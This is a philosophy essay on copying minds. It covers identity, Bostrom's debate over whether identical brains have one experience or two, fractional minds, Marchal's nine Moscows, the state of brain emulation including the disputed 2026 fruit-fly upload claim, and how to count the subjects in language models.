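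He makes a similar argument about copies built one after the other, where what Alice experiences now would depend on whether somebody builds another copy later. He concludes that Identity or Copiability is false. Since anyone can copy software, he also concludes that nobody will ever upload a person who has a lasting identity.

The second step is the weak one. "Both" can mean that there are now two women, each of whom sees one sky and remembers the scanner, rather than one woman who sees two skies. Neither woman's experience depends on the other's. Knight excludes this reading because he insists that they are the same Alice, but that is Kellett's problem about transitivity, which arises even if the copies are in neighbouring rooms. Relativity does rule out one solution, that the first copy is the real one.

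Knight therefore needs a strong defence of Identity. He argues that science depends on it, because a scientist who didn't expect to be the same person when the results came in would have no reason to trust her experiment. But scientists often finish experiments that their predecessors began. They need reliable memories and records, which they can have without Knight's kind of identity.

He also imagines a travel agent who offers you a week in Tahiti for $10,000. For $6,000, an exact copy of you will go instead while you lie under anaesthetic. Before choosing, you would want to know which holiday *you* would experience. This shows that people care about their own futures. But in ordinary life nobody has two futures, so our habits are a poor guide to such cases.

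Knight says that uploading still fails if Identity is false, because there is no lasting "me" to upload. A patient who agrees with Parfit could reply that the upload would have her memories and character, caused in the right way, and that this is all she wanted. Knight's argument counts against weak computationalism only if surviving means being numerically the same person.

### One experience or two?

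When the copies are in the same state, Knight treats what they feel as a single experience, even if they exist at different times. Bostrom (2006) argues against this view in *Quantity of experience*. He calls the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences "Duplication", and the view that they share one "Unification". How many experiences there are is a separate question from how many people there are, since one person might have two identical experiences, or two people might share one.

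Bostrom's first argument against Unification is ethical. According to Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no objection to it on that ground. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain. He thinks we should reject a view with this consequence.

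An infinite universe is a problem for Duplication too, because adding one pain to infinitely many still leaves infinitely many. But someone who accepts Duplication can at least say that this particular pain would not have existed if the torturer had not acted.

The second argument is that if identical experiences counted only once, our measurements would give us no evidence about the universe. For example, the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, some astronomers will measure 3.1 degrees because their instruments are faulty. We can trust our own reading of 2.7 because far more astronomers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if identical experiences counted only once, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 would occur once, and the wrong reading would be as common as the right one.

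Bostrom also finds it odd that your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop at 10:34. This objection is less convincing, because a defender of Unification can say that two brains in the same state both support the shared experience, whichever came first.

The philosopher Zuboff is the only defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap small parts between them until all the matter has changed places. He argues that you end up on the other side without ever jumping across the table, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whether we say that the brains swapped places or that they swapped their matter.

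### A sheet of insulation

If there are two experiences at the end of a copying process, there must be a stage at which the second one appears. Bostrom assumes that programs can be conscious and splits a computer down the middle:

1. A computer made of copper wires runs a conscious program.
2. Somebody imagines a plane running along the middle of every wire and component. No current crosses it.
3. Engineers slide a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
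4. They move the two halves apart and adjust the power supply so that each works as the whole computer did.

Imagining a plane changes nothing, and step 4 only moves two machines that are already separate, so the second experience must appear when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. The insulation prevents this detour. Bostrom concludes that what *would* have happened helps determine how many minds there are.

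Nothing blocks the wires, so the insulating sheet never stops any current, yet it turns one experience into two. Maudlin's machine Olympia raised the same difficulty. Anyone who can't believe that idle parts determine whether Olympia is conscious should also doubt that an idle sheet can double the number of experiences.

The engineers could insulate the computer gradually. If they split a single logic gate and immediately rejoin the two outputs, there is no second experience, because one gate is far too simple to have any experience. As the split sections get longer, they eventually contain enough of the program to support a fragment of a second experience. This suggests an answer to Aaronson's puzzle about a computer that runs three copies of your code and takes a majority vote to catch errors. There is one mind if the copies vote after every operation, but there are three for most of the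 day if they vote once a day.

### Could there be 0.85 of a mind?

Bostrom also considers unreliable hardware, imagining logic gates that each give the right output with a probability of 0.99. A run of 1,000 operations would then be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts, and a program long enough to implement a mind would almost never finish correctly. If one did, it is unclear whether the machine would have run the program or only produced the right states by luck.

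If each gate is a reliable device that a random fault sometimes disables, we can check whether any faults occurred. If none did, the machine ran the program. If some did and the outputs were still right, it only imitated the program. But a gate may contain no reliable device, just a basic tendency to give the right output 99 times in 100. We could then imagine a series of computers with less and less reliable gates, ending with one whose outputs are pure chance. The first computer has the experience and the last doesn't, but Bostrom thinks any line drawn between two neighbours in the series would be arbitrary.

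Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls gradually although its character stays the same. An unreliable computer might have 0.85 of a mind, and two computers with leaky insulation between them might have 1.78. A pain of 0.3 units would feel exactly like a full one, but there would be less of it, he says, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. But when one of two people recovers, that person feels better, whereas nobody feels better when a pain shrinks to 0.3 units. Bostrom allows that one could instead call it indeterminate whether the machine runs the program, though he thinks fractions describe such cases more precisely.

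He also uses the idea against Chalmers. As surgeons replace Joe's neurons with chips, Joe's experience might shrink in quantity while remaining just as vivid, so he would not be wrong to praise the bright uniforms. This weakens Chalmers's argument, but Joe's chips are as reliable as his neurons, so unreliability gives no reason to think that his experience would shrink.

### Nine identical Moscows

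In Marchal's example, a traveller is copied into one simulated Washington and nine identical simulated Moscows. The traveller's chance of ending up in Moscow depends on how we count the copies. It is 9/10 if every run counts and 1/2 if identical runs count once. Marchal chose simulations because engineers can make the nine runs exactly alike, which would be impossible with nine real cities.

Counting identical runs once makes the chance depend on trivial details. Suppose that the man in each simulated Moscow sees a coffee cup as soon as he arrives. If all nine cups are white, there is one kind of Moscow experience. If some are different colours, there are more:

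| Colours of cup in the nine Moscows | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Moscow if every run counts | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Chance of Moscow if identical runs count once | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 9/10 |

So by choosing nine different cups, the engineers could raise the chance of ending up in Moscow from 1/2 to 9/10. If the coffee came an hour later, the nine men would share one experience for an hour and then have nine different ones. It would be unclear which moment to count, as with the trip to Sydney.

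Counting every run also has a problem, because the chance of experiencing Moscow can change when nothing in the simulated city has changed. With one computer for each city, that chance is 1/2. If engineers slide insulation through the Moscow computer, they turn one run into two and raise the chance to 2/3. If the insulation leaks and there are 1.78 experiences of Moscow, the chance is 1.78/2.78, or about 64 per cent.

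The argument about astronomers favours counting every run. If all ten men bet on Moscow before opening their eyes, nine win. But a probability of 1/2 fits Marchal's principle about noticeable differences better, although he rejected that value to avoid predicting white noise. He called the difficulty an apparent weakness in his reasoning. He thought it did not refute the argument but nearly ended his hope of finding the probabilities by intuition.

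Weak computationalism doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't imply anything about how many experiences two identical replacements have.

### Deleting, pausing and running a mind twice

The two sides disagree more sharply about what people may do with a digital mind. In the table, "the implementation-dependent view" refers to the version in which an ordinary computer lacks some feature that consciousness requires.

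| What somebody does | Weak computationalism, if the program is detailed enough | Implementation-dependent view, on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a backup while the person is alive | She loses her insurance, but no experience stops | She loses insurance only if someone could have rebuilt her in a suitable body |
| Pauses the program and resumes it | She notices nothing | There is no experience to interrupt |
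| Pauses it and deletes every copy | Her life ends, though she never notices the end | Nobody's experience ends |
| Runs it twice with the same inputs | There are two experiences on Duplication and one on Unification | There is no experience in either run |

A stored backup has no experiences on either the computationalist or the physicalist view, so its value lies in what somebody could build from it. A physicalist who thinks she would survive in a new biological body has as much reason as a computationalist to protect a scan that a machine could use to build that body, though she would gain nothing from having a computer run the scan.

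A backup's age also matters, as in Lewis's insurance scheme. If the backup is a month old when the patient dies, the woman who wakes up will have no memory of that month.

Aaronson imagines a blackmailer who threatens to make a thousand copies of you and torture them all. If weak computationalism and Duplication are both true, this could mean a thousand times as much suffering. On Unification, a thousand identical tortures would be no worse than one, but this would not hold if they differed even slightly. If the implementation-dependent view is right and the blackmailer has only ordinary computers, you can ignore the threat because the copies would not suffer.

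### How close is anyone to copying a brain?

Nobody can yet make a digital copy of a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If we asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Marchal's traveller takes his diary into the scanner, but the diary alone would not be enough to rebuild him.

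To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. This destroys the original, as the Helsinki scanner does, and records very little about the molecules that determine how strongly neurons affect one another. Researchers can measure neural activity only while the animal is alive, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no case of anyone recording more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

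| | Wiring | Activity of single neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), 300 neurons | Mapped in several animals | About half the neurons | Basic movements, such as crawling in a zigzag |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain photographed, with corrections to the map under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch each signal | Parts of the brain and simple swimming |
| Adult fruit fly, about 140,000 brain neurons | Mapped | Parts of the brain | Whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
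| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, with larger volumes planned | About a million neurons, or roughly 1% | Detailed models of small regions |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny regions in hospital patients | Very simplified models of about the right size |

In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

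Zanichelli and colleagues also treat the necessary level of detail as an open question. In one experiment, researchers stimulated worm neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring, partly because chemicals also carry messages outside the connections. So a wiring diagram isn't enough to predict activity even in an animal with 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues don't address consciousness or the preservation of personality.

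In March 2026, Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections that controls a virtual body. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, Eon had combined existing models of the brain and the body, and some neuroscientists accused the company of misrepresenting its work. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, acknowledged in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the team couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, so they had to link the brain model to the virtual body using what they knew about how a fly's brain controls movement.

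Two weeks later, a group led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton connected a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until it moved like a fly (The Transmitter, *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*). A reviewer of the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*, called Eon's talk of "brain uploading" deceptive. Eon's brain model is more than a trick, since it does use a real fly's wiring. But if a model of a worm's brain can drive the same kind of body convincingly, a video of a walking fly is poor evidence that Eon's model works as a fly's brain does. Carboncopies, which promotes research on brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for agreed definitions and tests.

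One useful test would be whether a model behaves like the particular fly it came from. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. Researchers could record a fly's habits before scanning it, then check whether the model turned the same way. A match would be evidence that they had copied that fly's behaviour and not just a typical fly's.

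### What would the subject be in a language model?

Companies already copy, pause and rerun language models, so the question of how to count them arises whether or not the models experience anything. Weak computationalism doesn't imply that they do, because it concerns replacements for a person's brain, and a language model isn't one.

The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a company can load onto many machines. Suppose 200 machines each run a copy of one model, and together they handle 50,000 conversations. If there were any subjects, there might be one, the model itself; 200, one for each running copy; or 50,000, one for each conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, discusses Chalmers's version of this list, which also separates the physical machine from the "virtual" instance it runs.

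In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. The machine is a poor candidate for what we talk to because, as Rethink Priorities points out, different hardware may produce successive replies in the same chat. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the virtual entity to a website's shopping cart, which keeps track of what you put in it even though computers in several countries may maintain it.

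The shopping cart example shows that a virtual thing can last while its hardware changes, but nobody thinks the cart has experiences. Chalmers claims only that these entities have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether they are conscious. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether such beliefs are real, and doubts that asking where the model is physically located will help them much. According to integrated information theory, a conversation spread over several machines could not be a single subject, because physical connections determine a subject's boundaries.

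A conversation might also contain more than one candidate. Shanahan describes language models as playing many characters at once, any of which could appear in the next reply. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) takes a different approach, inspired by Wittgenstein, on which nothing is left to explain once we have described how people use words such as "consciousness". On that approach, we might have to decide how to count these entities, because there would be no hidden fact about their number to discover.

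If Chalmers is right about the thread, ordinary use of a chatbot resembles the traveller's journeys. The thread pauses whenever the user stops typing, and may resume a year later on another machine. If the user returns to an earlier message and asks for a new reply while keeping the old one, two threads share a past. If two strangers type the same words into systems with the same settings and no randomness, their threads will match at every step until one person types something different.
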